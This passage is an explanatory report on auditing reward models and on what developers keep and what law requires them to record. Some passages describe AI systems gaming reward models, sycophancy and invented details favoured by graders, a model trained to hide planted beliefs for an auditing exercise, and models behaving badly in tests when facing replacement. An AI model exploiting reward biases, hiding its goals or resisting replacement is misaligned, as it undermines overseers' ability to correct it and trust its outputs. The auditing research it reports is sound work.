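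The researchers also tested whether reward models prefer the writing style of particular language models, which few people would think to check. They measured how typical each answer was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model had some with a magnitude between 0.2 and 0.4. So a small part of a score can reflect which language model the answer sounds like.

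With access to the weights, an auditor can also test whether a bias has a simple cause inside the network. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Fein and colleagues calculated the difference between the average activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, then removed the component along that difference from the activations before the model calculated its score. This greatly reduced the penalty for hedging. Similar corrections reduced the length bias and, in some models, a bias towards answers in certain positions in a list. Applying all the corrections together lowered average accuracy on a standard benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

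The correction failed for sycophancy. Removing the component for agreement with the user made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or caused other problems. Agreement is often appropriate because users are often right, and the reward models seem to have learned its good and bad forms together.

### Measuring many features at once

Editing answers tests one feature at a time. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated the effect of 19 features from existing answers. It used a public dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 pairs of conversations, in which human raters had picked the more helpful or harmless one. It also used two versions of an OpenAssistant reward model, one trained on this dataset and an earlier one that was not.

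GPT-4 labelled each conversation for 19 features. The dataset was meant to teach two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, but a reward model might also pick up the other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, by accident. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the score with the others held constant. This estimate is called the feature imprint.

In the earlier version, the imprint of harmlessness was −0.85, so harmless text scored slightly lower than harmful text. After training on Anthropic's data, it rose to 2.09, on a scale where scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. This comparison is about as close as anyone has come to measuring how a particular dataset changed a reward model. An auditor with only the final reward model could have measured the 2.09 but not the change. The comparison was possible only because both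 versions and the data were public.

Even after training, the reward model disagreed with the raters on 26% of the pairs. On 8% of all pairs, it had agreed with them before training but not after. Revel and colleagues call this disagreement "alignment resistance", but the fault may often be in the data rather than the reward model. GPT-4's labels matched the raters' choices 86% of the time on pairs where the reward model agreed with the raters both before and after training, but only 34% of the time where it disagreed with them both times. On 73% of all pairs, GPT-4's labels gave no reason to prefer either answer, and the researchers often couldn't tell the answers apart.

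The reward model may have learned what most raters wanted, so its scores conflict with the choices they made carelessly. Or the two AI systems may apply the same standard of helpfulness, one that some raters sincerely reject. An auditor can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers ran a small follow-up in which a language model rewrote 1% of the pairs, changing the style but keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters dropped from 74% to 71%. The only significant effects involved tone. For instance, when a rejected answer became more positive, the odds that the reward model would newly disagree with the raters rose by 12%. The effects are small, and the whole exercise depends on labels from a language model, some of which changed when the researchers tried other models.

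### Searching for biases nobody suspected

All these tests start with a list of biases that researchers already suspect. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose the biases instead, and tests this method on the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that led the benchmark.

The search runs separately for each topic, such as requests for debugging help or for the assistant's opinion of a politician. It works like selective breeding:

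1. Several language models answer questions on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the answers and scores and proposes features that might explain the high scores.
3. A rewriting model adds or removes each feature while changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the one it prefers.
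4. The search keeps features that the reward model favours and the judge dislikes, generates variations on them, and tests again.

The remaining candidates were then tested on new questions with three different rewriting models. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, all from 7 of those topics. Ten of the candidates passed a final test on unseen questions.

The strangest preference was for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by luck. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model suggested that typos might raise the score. Typos and repeated words lowered it, but a third variation, extra spaces, raised it by 0.91 points. In the next round, which used its own batch of questions, triple spaces raised the score by 0.41 points, but the judge preferred them only 3% of the time.

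More worryingly, when a user asked about an event that never happened, the reward model favoured answers with an unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers then added subtle invented details to such answers, which raised the score by an average of 2.52 points. Taken at face value, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from that gap that 93% of raters would prefer the invented details, but the judge preferred them 16% of the time.

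Some of the other confirmed biases are debatable, such as suggesting that a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, or adding a short checklist for reporting bad behaviour to the police. These counted as biases because Claude preferred the answers without them and the researchers agreed after reading them. The method really finds differences between two models' judgments, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge this when they suggest using it to compare two models when neither is strictly better. A regulator who used it would have to decide whose judgment to use as the standard.

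The search can also miss biases. To measure how often, the researchers planted artificial biases in a reward model and checked whether the language model detected them. It often did, even when random noise was much larger than the planted effect, but it did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the relevant feature. They ran only ten trials per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain. Such a search could have caught the goblins if a few had appeared in the sampled answers, or if some variation had happened to lead to them.

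Biases can also be confined to a topic. Lists had an average effect of only 0.02 points on the Skywork model's scores across a broad mix of questions, but they added 2.30 points when users asked how to do an everyday task. Finding no bias on general questions is therefore weak evidence that there is none on medical or political ones.

### Turning the scores into a rubric

An auditor might prefer a readable summary of everything a reward model rewards. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a method OpenAI developed to produce one. ARGO searches for a written rubric that leads a language model to make the same choices as the reward model. OpenAI applied it to its own reward models, so the paper offers a rare look at reward models inside a leading company.

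The search minimises

average of KL(reward model's preference, judge's preference given the rubric)

over many pairs of answers. Suppose the reward model gives an 80% chance that answer A is better. A judge that also arrives at 80% incurs no penalty. A judge at 50% incurs a penalty of 0.19, and one at 20% a penalty of 0.83. The judge itself never changes, so the only way to reduce the penalty is to write a better rubric.

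The method repeats four steps. A language model writes candidate rubrics to describe the reward model, and the judge applies each one to a set of answer pairs to see how closely its choices match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write the kinds of rubric that match well, and a summary of earlier attempts goes into the instructions for the next round.

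OpenAI did this for reward models trained on data from two groups of people. Group A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and group B were experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for A put concrete results, such as code or lists, above accuracy, describing them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and using a confident, affirming tone. The rubric for B favoured exact answers without extras, short refusals, and honesty about what the assistant had done.

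Ordinary users and experts saw different prompts and answers, and Sodhi and colleagues state that the rubrics reflect differences in both the people and the material. This result therefore doesn't establish that ordinary users want flattery and experts want facts. OpenAI would have to show both groups the same material to separate the two effects.

The results bear on whether a reward model records what its developer intended. OpenAI plainly did not want to reward confident inaccuracy, and the post concludes that "human preferences are not automatically human intent". In a second example, a reward model trained on people's judgments of how web pages looked preferred a page with broken buttons to a plainer one. The raters had judged appearance, as they were asked to, so anyone who used the scores as a general measure of a good web page would have been training for appearance instead.

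For group A, rubrics trained on the reward model's choices were about 76% accurate, so they got about one pair in four wrong, where guessing would get one in two wrong. Rubrics trained directly on the users' choices were about 64% accurate. OpenAI attributes the difference to the reward model smoothing out the noise in individual choices, which would be another reason to keep the reward model as well as the data. However, elsewhere in the post OpenAI defines accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If that definition applies here, the rubrics trained on the reward model's choices had a built-in advantage.

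The rubrics also changed a lot during the search. An intermediate one for group B gave 5% of the weight to safety and 20% to accuracy. Later ones agreed better with the reward model but dropped most of the explicit weights and left the judge to balance the criteria. An outsider shown the intermediate rubric might have reported that OpenAI gives safety a weight of 5%, although that number came from the search and not from a decision at the company. The later rubrics are more accurate partly because the judge fills in what they leave out.

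*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check such descriptions. Given two answers to the same prompt, a language model names a feature that might explain why one scored higher. A second model adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall. Explanations from GPT-4o passed both tests only 35 to 38% of the time, depending on which of three open reward models they were meant to explain. Explanations from models that the researchers trained for this task passed 38 to 48% of the time.

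The rewriting model may have caused some of the failures, but plausible explanations of a score are evidently wrong more often than not. Combining many explanations doesn't always help either. For one reward model, the summary listed a preference for plain, unembellished answers and another for friendly, validating ones, though each may hold for different questions.

### Looking inside the network

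The remaining approach is to examine how the network computes its score. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. They hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable idea, such as refusing a dangerous request.

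Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, applied this to reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters that they had trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. Their dictionary had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. For each feature they compared its total activity in the answers raters had chosen with its total activity in the answers they had rejected:

score = (chosen − rejected) / (chosen + rejected + C)

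where C is the average total across all features, which stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then examined the features with the largest differences and rated how relevant each was to safety. The researchers kept 32 that received the top rating. In a check on 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave identical ratings more than 80% of the time.

They also tested whether the features mattered. They used the features to find the comparisons that did most to teach safe behaviour, reversed the raters' choices in a small share of these, and trained new reward models on the altered data. The new models did much worse on safety and about as well as before on ordinary chat, so the features had identified something real about the training data.

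The labels on individual features deserve more suspicion. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. By the formula, its score of 0.59 means it was more active in the answers raters chose in safety comparisons than in the ones they rejected. Perhaps it responds to refusals that mention the harm in question. Whatever the reason, an auditor who reported only the label would have given the wrong impression.

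*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) proposes building a sparse autoencoder into the reward model so that people can read its scores feature by feature. This could make future reward models easier to audit, but it doesn't help with those already in storage. Sparse autoencoders also don't reliably beat simpler methods. Wang and colleagues used them to look for undesirable features that raised the Skywork model's scores, and found this less fruitful than asking a language model to propose biases and then testing for them.

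### Does a bias in the reward model reach the assistant?

None of these studies trained an assistant to see whether it picked up the biases they found. Wang and colleagues point out that it may not, because some of the favoured text is very unlike anything an assistant would write.

To tell which of a reward model's biases are likely to affect the product, an auditor needs to know what the base model tends to write. The ideal formula for a trained policy shows why. If the base model uses triple spaces in one answer in a billion, a 0.41-point reward advantage raises this to about 60 in a billion even with a strong push (β = 10), which is still too rare for users to notice. If it invents details about a fictitious event 10% of the time, a 2.52-point advantage raises this to 58% with a much weaker push (β = 1).

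Shapira and colleagues' work on sycophancy is still the best evidence that a bias carries over. The effect may be small for length bias. When Fein and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, correcting the length bias raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

It's also unclear how much these results tell us about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Apart from OpenAI's study, the audits used reward models that anyone can download, some of them small or old, and nobody has reported that any of these was used to train a major commercial assistant. Biases differ even among the public models, with some favoring longer responses and others shorter ones, so we have no good reason to assume that a company's private reward model has any particular bias found in the audits.

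OpenAI's study does examine the company's own private reward models, but it doesn't specify which products they helped train. Outsiders can't repeat the study because they have only excerpts from a few rubrics and one example web page, all selected by OpenAI.

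## What would a usable archive contain, and what do developers keep now?

To repeat OpenAI's study of its own reward models in ten years, an auditor would need those reward models, the judge that applied the rubrics and the pairs of answers it compared. A developer may need to keep more than one reward model per assistant, because an assistant may have learned from a series of reward models and other graders.

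### One assistant, many graders

In 2022 Anthropic was replacing its reward models about once a week, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked to the company's best assistant so far and compared its answers. Anthropic trained new reward models on the new and old comparisons together, then used those models to train new assistants. The aim was to collect comparisons between better answers, because the existing data had few of them. Better answers were harder to tell apart. A late reward model agreed with the raters on 74% of comparisons drawn from the earliest assistants and 67% of those drawn from the latest.

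Anthropic trained a fresh assistant in each cycle, so an archivist would mainly need to match each assistant with its reward model. Meta's method left a more complicated history. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on an earlier family of Meta's open models, describes five successive versions of the chat model. The current version wrote several answers to each prompt, the best reward model available at the time picked one, and the next version learned to imitate the picks. Version 3 learned only from version 2's answers and got worse at writing rhyming poems, so Meta brought back top answers from all the earlier rounds. Later versions therefore learned from answers that several different reward models had probably picked. Meta's smaller models learned from answers written by the largest one, so a record of their training has to cover the largest model's training too.

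*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the reward model and the assistant on different data. In each of six rounds, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons it had collected so far, but used only the latest batches to train the assistant with direct preference optimization (DPO).

When developers combine several reward models, the reward also depends on the rule for combining them. For *Llama 2*, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both with scores between 0 and 1. It tagged prompts that might draw unsafe answers. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9. If its safety score is 0.16, the reward is 0.9, but if its safety score is 0.14, the reward is 0.14. Nobody could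 discover this drop by examining the two reward models, because it comes from the rule that combines their scores.

Meta then rescaled the rewards to a standard spread and subtracted the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Llama 2* gives the penalty weight as 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. These weights are hard to interpret without knowing that the rewards were rescaled.

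A more recent open report, *Olmo 3*, describes five graders. Three are programs that check mathematics, code and explicit constraints. The other two use a language model to score chat answers from 0 to 1, one with a reference answer and one without. The judge is Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off. It reads up to 32,768 tokens and writes at most 2,048. For code, the team tried two reward rules on the same tests. A program that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0.9 under one rule and nothing under the other.

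### The parts of a reward record

A usable record therefore needs at least these parts.

| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Reward model weights, tokenizer and input format | The network won't run, or it splits the text wrongly and returns plausible but false scores |
| Rubrics and grader prompts | Nobody can tell what a language-model grader was looking for |
| Exact version and settings of any judge model | The same rubric gives different scores |
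| Rule and weights for combining graders | Nobody can tell which answer training favoured overall |
| Penalty strength and amount of training | Nobody can estimate how far the reward moved the assistant |
| Preference data and rater instructions | An odd score could be a policy, a habit or a mistake |
| Training prompts | Nobody knows where the reward applied |
| Dates of use | An auditor may test the wrong version |
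| The policy before and after training | Nobody can check what the reward changed |

Rater instructions are easy to overlook, but without them a later reader can misinterpret the data. When Anthropic collected comparisons about harmlessness, it asked crowdworkers to provoke the assistant and then pick the *more* harmful of two answers. A reader who took those picks for preferences would conclude that the company wanted the more harmful answers.

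The same instructions explain why the assistants trained this way tended to refuse harmful requests flatly. Because the crowdworkers kept choosing the worse answer, the conversations contained few examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, and a flat refusal was probably enough to earn a high score. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". An auditor with only the reward model might conclude that Anthropic preferred curt refusals.

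A usable archive would also record how strongly raters preferred one response over another. Meta's raters graded every choice on four levels, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure, and Meta trained the reward models to leave a wider gap in score where the preference was clear. On Meta's own safety test, the safety reward model agreed with raters on 94.3% of the clearest choices and only 55.3% of the most doubtful ones. An auditor who finds that a reward model disagrees with its raters would want to know whether those choices were clear or doubtful. For Llama 3, Meta dropped the close calls before training, so an archive of the training set alone would make the raters look more decisive than they were.

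Reward models trained on identical data can still end up with different values if they start from different base models. In a 2026 study, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with the same comparisons and settings. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped closing. In further runs, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. Reproducing a reward model's values therefore requires knowing its base model as well as its preference data.

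There can be many rubrics, because a language model can write a separate one for each question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a prompt for doing this, which supplies the question and a reference answer. Each rubric item has a title, a description and a weight, and belongs to one of four categories: essential, important, optional or pitfall. The archive has to hold the rubrics themselves, not just the prompt, because running the prompt again could produce different items.

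If the judge belongs to another company, the developer usually can't archive it. When Anthropic retires a model, for example, it tells customers in *Model deprecations* to switch to the recommended replacement as soon as possible. A developer that had used the retired model as a grader could keep only the scores already given, so developers should store those scores with the graded answers. The *Olmo 3* team avoided this problem by choosing a judge with public weights.

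The list of training prompts matters because a grader influences only the answers it scores. *Olmo 3* used about 105,000 prompts in reinforcement learning for its reasoning model. About 21,000 of these were general chat, so the language-model judge, the grader that relies most on subjective judgment, covered about a fifth of the prompts. Before training, the team also had the smaller model attempt each prompt eight times and dropped the prompts it got right more than 62.5% of the time. Someone who had the graders but not this list would overestimate how much they affected the model on tasks it could already do.

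### Reward Reports

A usable archive also needs a record of which version of each part was in use when, and why it changed. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper that predates ChatGPT, proposed a way to keep one. It divides a machine-learning task into the data, the model and the thing being optimised. Datasheets already documented data and model cards documented models, so the paper proposed a Reward Report for the third.

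*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a template with six sections: system details, optimisation intent, institutional interface, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Several of its questions would suit an archive of reward models. Developers who fill it in give the dates when a reward was in force, the measures that went into it and, separately, the measures they monitored but chose not to reward. They also explain how they scaled and combined several terms into one, describe known cases of gaming, and name the events that would make them revisit the report. A changelog records the date of each update and the reason for it.

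It is useful to record intent separately because a grader's scores can't show what its developers intended. If OpenAI had kept such a report for GPT-4o, the April 2025 entry would have covered the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, how it was scaled and why it was added. The expert testers' doubts would have fit naturally in the evaluation section.

Gilbert and colleagues tried the template on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that Meta launched in August 2022 and planned to improve with user feedback. They worked with its designers and drew on documents Meta had published. The exercise raised questions about how often Meta would retrain the model, who could veto its public operation and what outputs would make the company take it offline.

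A Reward Report is the developer's own account, and a developer could fill one in without keeping any of the files it describes. It works best as an index to an archive. It also covers topics such as stakeholders and ways to contest decisions, which someone reconstructing a training run could skip.

### When there is no reward model to keep

A developer with no separate reward network to store can keep a pair of checkpoints instead, meaning saved copies of the policy from just before and just after training. The rearranged formula behind DPO then gives an implicit reward:

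reward = (1/β) × log(probability after / probability before) + a constant for each prompt

where β is the push towards reward. (Christian and colleagues print β where this has 1/β, but their own formula for the trained policy implies 1/β.) If an answer became three times as likely and β was 1, its implicit reward is 1.1 points higher than that of an answer whose probability didn't change.

The "before" copy has to be the exact model that entered the training stage. In *Olmo 3*, the reasoning model that went into DPO was a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates. A developer that kept both checkpoints but did not record the averaging weights would have lost the "before" copy. In a series of training stages, each "after" copy can serve as the next "before" copy, so six stages need seven checkpoints.

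The formula gives a result for almost any two models, whether or not a reward caused the difference between them, which is a reason for caution. Christian and colleagues applied it to Gemma and Llama, though nobody made Llama by training Gemma. In that imaginary training run, the most rewarded word would have been "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting mark, the most punished would have been "Love". The formula also doesn't describe the actual training when a developer trains without the KL penalty, as in *Olmo 3*. The ratio is then the reward that would have produced the change under ideal conditions.

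Very rare words make the raw ratio noisy. A word whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million has a log ratio of 9.2. A word that rises from 20% to 60% has a log ratio of only 1.1, although users would notice that change constantly. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score = ½ × (before + after) × log(after / before)

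The common word now scores 0.44 and the junk word about 0.00000005.

This weighting helps auditors find changes that dominate one-word answers, but it makes rare habits hard to find. Suppose a word such as "goblin" rises from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. It has the same proportional rise as the common word, and so the same implicit reward, but its weighted score is 20,000 times smaller.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, August 2026) handles the noise differently. It runs both checkpoints over ordinary web text and compares their logits, the raw scores a language model gives every token before converting them to probabilities. With the suggested settings, it takes the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts and lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists.

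At any position, a difference in logits equals the log ratio plus a constant, so each list ranks tokens exactly as the unweighted implicit reward would. Counting protects against noise because a junk token is unlikely to rise in thousands of unrelated contexts. A rare word can score highly if training raised it consistently, so the method has a better chance of detecting something like the goblins, provided the habit shows up in ordinary text.

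The most relevant test used a model that other researchers had trained, for an auditing exercise, to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then to hide them. In an earlier contest, some teams failed to uncover the secret after tens of hours. A single pass of Diff Mining on an open copy of the model found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One of the top ten tokens was "chocolate", which matches a planted belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish.

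Someone still has to work out what the tokens mean. "Kotlin", a programming language, came fifth, but nothing in the list indicated that the belief concerned a penalty for one feature of Kotlin code. Results also depended on the texts. Words for colours appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, because the belief about colours applied to answers in Spanish.

The method needs no access to the models' internals, but the two checkpoints must share a tokenizer. An extension sorts the tokens into groups when training covered more than one subject. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking and computer code, it produced one group for each subject and a third made up mostly of fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents.

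In both studies, the researchers planted their targets by fine-tuning. A harder check would be to recover the reward from a full reinforcement learning run and compare it with the real reward model. A developer with a complete archive could do this. Until someone does, paired checkpoints are a sensible backup to the graders but not a replacement for them.

### What an archive would cost

Storage is cheap. A reward model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so fifty versions take up 7 terabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a round figure for ordinary cloud storage, one copy of all fifty would cost $1,680 a year, and three copies in different places would cost about $5,000. The policies can be much larger. Seven checkpoints of a model with a trillion parameters take up 14 terabytes, which would add $280 a month, or $3,360 a year, for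 one copy.

The human judgments take up little space. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2*, averaging about 800 tokens per example. At four bytes per token, that is under 5 gigabytes of text, a small fraction of the size of one large reward model.

Keeping old graders working is harder. The same weights can give slightly different results in different software. *Olmo 3* includes a correction for this because the program that generated answers during training and the program that updated the model assigned different probabilities to the same text. Its code grader ran programs on a commercial cloud service, and some of the tests penalised slow code, so a program that failed in 2025 might pass later on faster machines.

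An archive should include the software needed to run the reward model and a file of sample answers with their original scores. Anyone who revives the model can then score the samples again and check whether the results match. Anthropic says it retires assistants because the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in proportion to their number. Archived reward models avoid this cost because they don't have to stay online.

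Keeping an archive secure and private probably costs more than storing it. A complete reward record contains much of the recipe for a commercial product, so every copy needs protection from thieves and careless staff. The data can include users' conversations and ratings, which a company may have a legal duty to delete. It can also include dangerous material, since Anthropic's crowdworkers were trying to get models to help with things like bank robberies. A developer could reduce these risks by storing the graders separately from the conversations and giving fewer people access to the conversations, but this would slow some later audits.

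### What developers keep now

Anthropic has made the clearest public promise about old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), the company promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it deploys for "significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It called this a "small and low-cost first step". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that it went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

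Anthropic doesn't mention reward models, so it is unclear whether the promise covers them. A reward model that scores millions of training answers is arguably in significant internal use. But most of the reasons Anthropic gives apply to models that people talk to: users grow attached to particular versions, some models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and models might have preferences that matter morally. Only the wish to study past models clearly applies to reward models too. Anthropic probably had its Claude assistants in mind.

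Anthropic's later statements leave unclear whether its promise to preserve weights covers reward models. On January 5, 2026, the company retired Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through its full retirement process, but kept it available to paying users. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* repeats the promise without mentioning reward models. In late November 2026, the company's page on retired models still included the promise.

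The promise may also cover only one of the two models needed to compute an implicit reward. It covers the finished assistant, but the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning is not publicly released and may not count as a model in significant internal use. If so, Anthropic could delete that checkpoint without breaking its promise, and would lose the means of working out what the training changed. Anthropic also writes a report on each retired model, which includes an interview with the model about its development and use. The company has not said that these reports will list the graders used to train the model.

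Open projects offer better examples of record-keeping. *Olmo 3* names the judge and includes the training prompts, judge prompts and settings, so an outsider could rebuild much of the training reward. Christian and colleagues saved each reward model every 1,000 steps for their study of inherited values, and they published checkpoints and code. The saved checkpoints let them see when the difference between the Llama and Gemma versions stopped shrinking, which they could not have learned from the final weights alone. But these were small research models that nobody used to train a commercial assistant.

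No developer appears to have promised publicly to keep its reward models, its rubrics or the weights that combined them, though developers may keep them anyway. OpenAI still had scored training outputs when it investigated the goblins, so it keeps some of this material for at least a while. But it has not published how long, and it could delete the material without breaking any commitment it has made about reward models.

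## What must developers already record or show by law?

Deleting an old reward model usually wouldn't break the law either. The table lists the rules that come closest to forbidding it. Most of them require only a written description of how a company built a system or what the system is for, and none requires a developer to keep a reward model.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must record or show | Retention period | Who may see it |
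|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose AI models | How they trained the model and what it is meant to optimise for | 10 years, under the Code of Practice | Regulators, on request |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Intended uses; for big companies, also risk management | 5 years for anything they redact | The public |
| US federal procurement guidance | Companies selling language models to agencies | Usage policies and model cards, sometimes training details | Depends on the contract | The agency |
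| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Providers of services to the public | Training data, labelling rules and algorithms | None given | Inspectors |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small ones | The main criteria behind recommendations | None given | Users |

### The EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has required technical documentation from providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. *Annex XI* lists the required contents, including the training methods, the key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The detail required depends on the model's size and risk. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Training with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is enough to put a model in that category (Chan, *Requirements for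 Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

The word "designed" refers to the developer's aims, which may differ from what the graders rewarded. If OpenAI had documented its Nerdy personality this way, it could truthfully have written that it was optimising for playfulness and enthusiasm for science, without mentioning that the graders also rewarded references to goblins.

The same clause covers the relevance of "the different parameters", which is ambiguous. Elsewhere in the Annex, "parameters" means a network's weights, but nobody can explain the relevance of each of a trillion weights. It makes more sense to read the phrase as the factors that training optimises and how much each one counts. A developer that combines several graders would then have to document how much each grader counts. The GPT-4o case suggests that this balance can determine whether training favours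 candour or flattery. But this is only one reading, and the official form repeats the phrase without defining it.

The form comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain how they comply by other means. In one box on the form, companies describe the training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for, in a recommended 400 words. The sample answer describes a model that learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences "to align the model with human values". A regulator couldn't tell from this answer whose preferences were used, what instructions the raters followed, or whether there was a reward model.

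Other boxes on the form would fill some of the gaps. In them, the provider writes 200 words on the reasons for key design choices, 300 on how it obtained and annotated its data, and 200 on measures against bias. But the sample suggests that a vague answer may be enough.

A developer with several graders could give a much better answer in the same space. For the reasoning version of *Olmo 3*, it might read:

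The developer first trained the model on 200,000 pairs of answers to favour answers from a 32-billion-parameter model over those from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning then used about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked answers to mathematics problems, code and compliance with explicit constraints. On about 21,000 general chat prompts, Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode off, scored answers from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing them with a reference answer. The developer applied no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

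That takes fewer than 80 words. The remaining 320 could cover how the developer combined the graders, any gaming it noticed and what it changed between versions. A regulator could then see which kind of reward applied where, but would still have to run the judge to find out how much it favours flattery.

Companies that sign the code must keep old versions of their documentation until 10 years after the model goes on the market. They must also update the documentation when something relevant changes, including when they release a new version of the same model. A new reward, like the one OpenAI added to GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings, would arguably count as a relevant change. The 10-year rule covers only the documentation, so a company could delete the reward model itself as soon as training ended.

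Few people would see the description. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would receive it only on request. It must state a legal basis and a purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. National regulators must make their requests through the AI Office, and everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model don't get this part of the form. The Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter* encourages signatories to consider publishing some of what they document.

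Annex XI also requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe in detail any adversarial testing and any adaptations, "including alignment and fine-tuning". This seems to cover training with a reward model, but again providers only have to describe it.

Signatories with such models also have to tell the AI Office how they intend the model to behave, including its principles, how it should prioritise them, what it should refuse and its system prompt. Chan suggests looking for indirect evidence when the AI Office suspects that a company has left something out. For example, testing for sycophancy suggests that the company doesn't want a sycophantic model, and how it generates and filters training data suggests which traits it does want. Reward models and rubrics could also serve as evidence, as long as the AI Office asked about odd scores before treating them as intended.

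### Could the EU demand the reward model itself?

The EU AI Act's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the European Commission request any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission can also go beyond written descriptions by evaluating a model or appointing independent experts to do so, according to its *Article 92* page.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't watch the evaluation.

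The regulation provides access to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned" that the evaluation needs, but it isn't clear that this covers a reward model. A provider could argue that its reward model is a separate, unreleased network and so not an element of the released model. The Commission could reply that employee-level access includes anything employees can run. The provider's argument would be weaker for DeepSeek-V4, which learned to grade its own answers, because the final grader and the released model are the same network. But the argument could still apply to the rewards used for the specialist models that the developers distilled into DeepSeek-V4.

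Article 91 looks like the safer route. The Commission could send a company a thousand pairs of answers and ask how its reward model scores them, since scores clearly count as information. The Commission would still have to show that it needed the scores to assess compliance. Neither article requires a company to keep its reward model in case the Commission asks about it.

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An amending law that had come into force on July 27 delayed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, but the National Law Review notes that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

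The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, writes Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said requests had covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Her list doesn't include training rewards.

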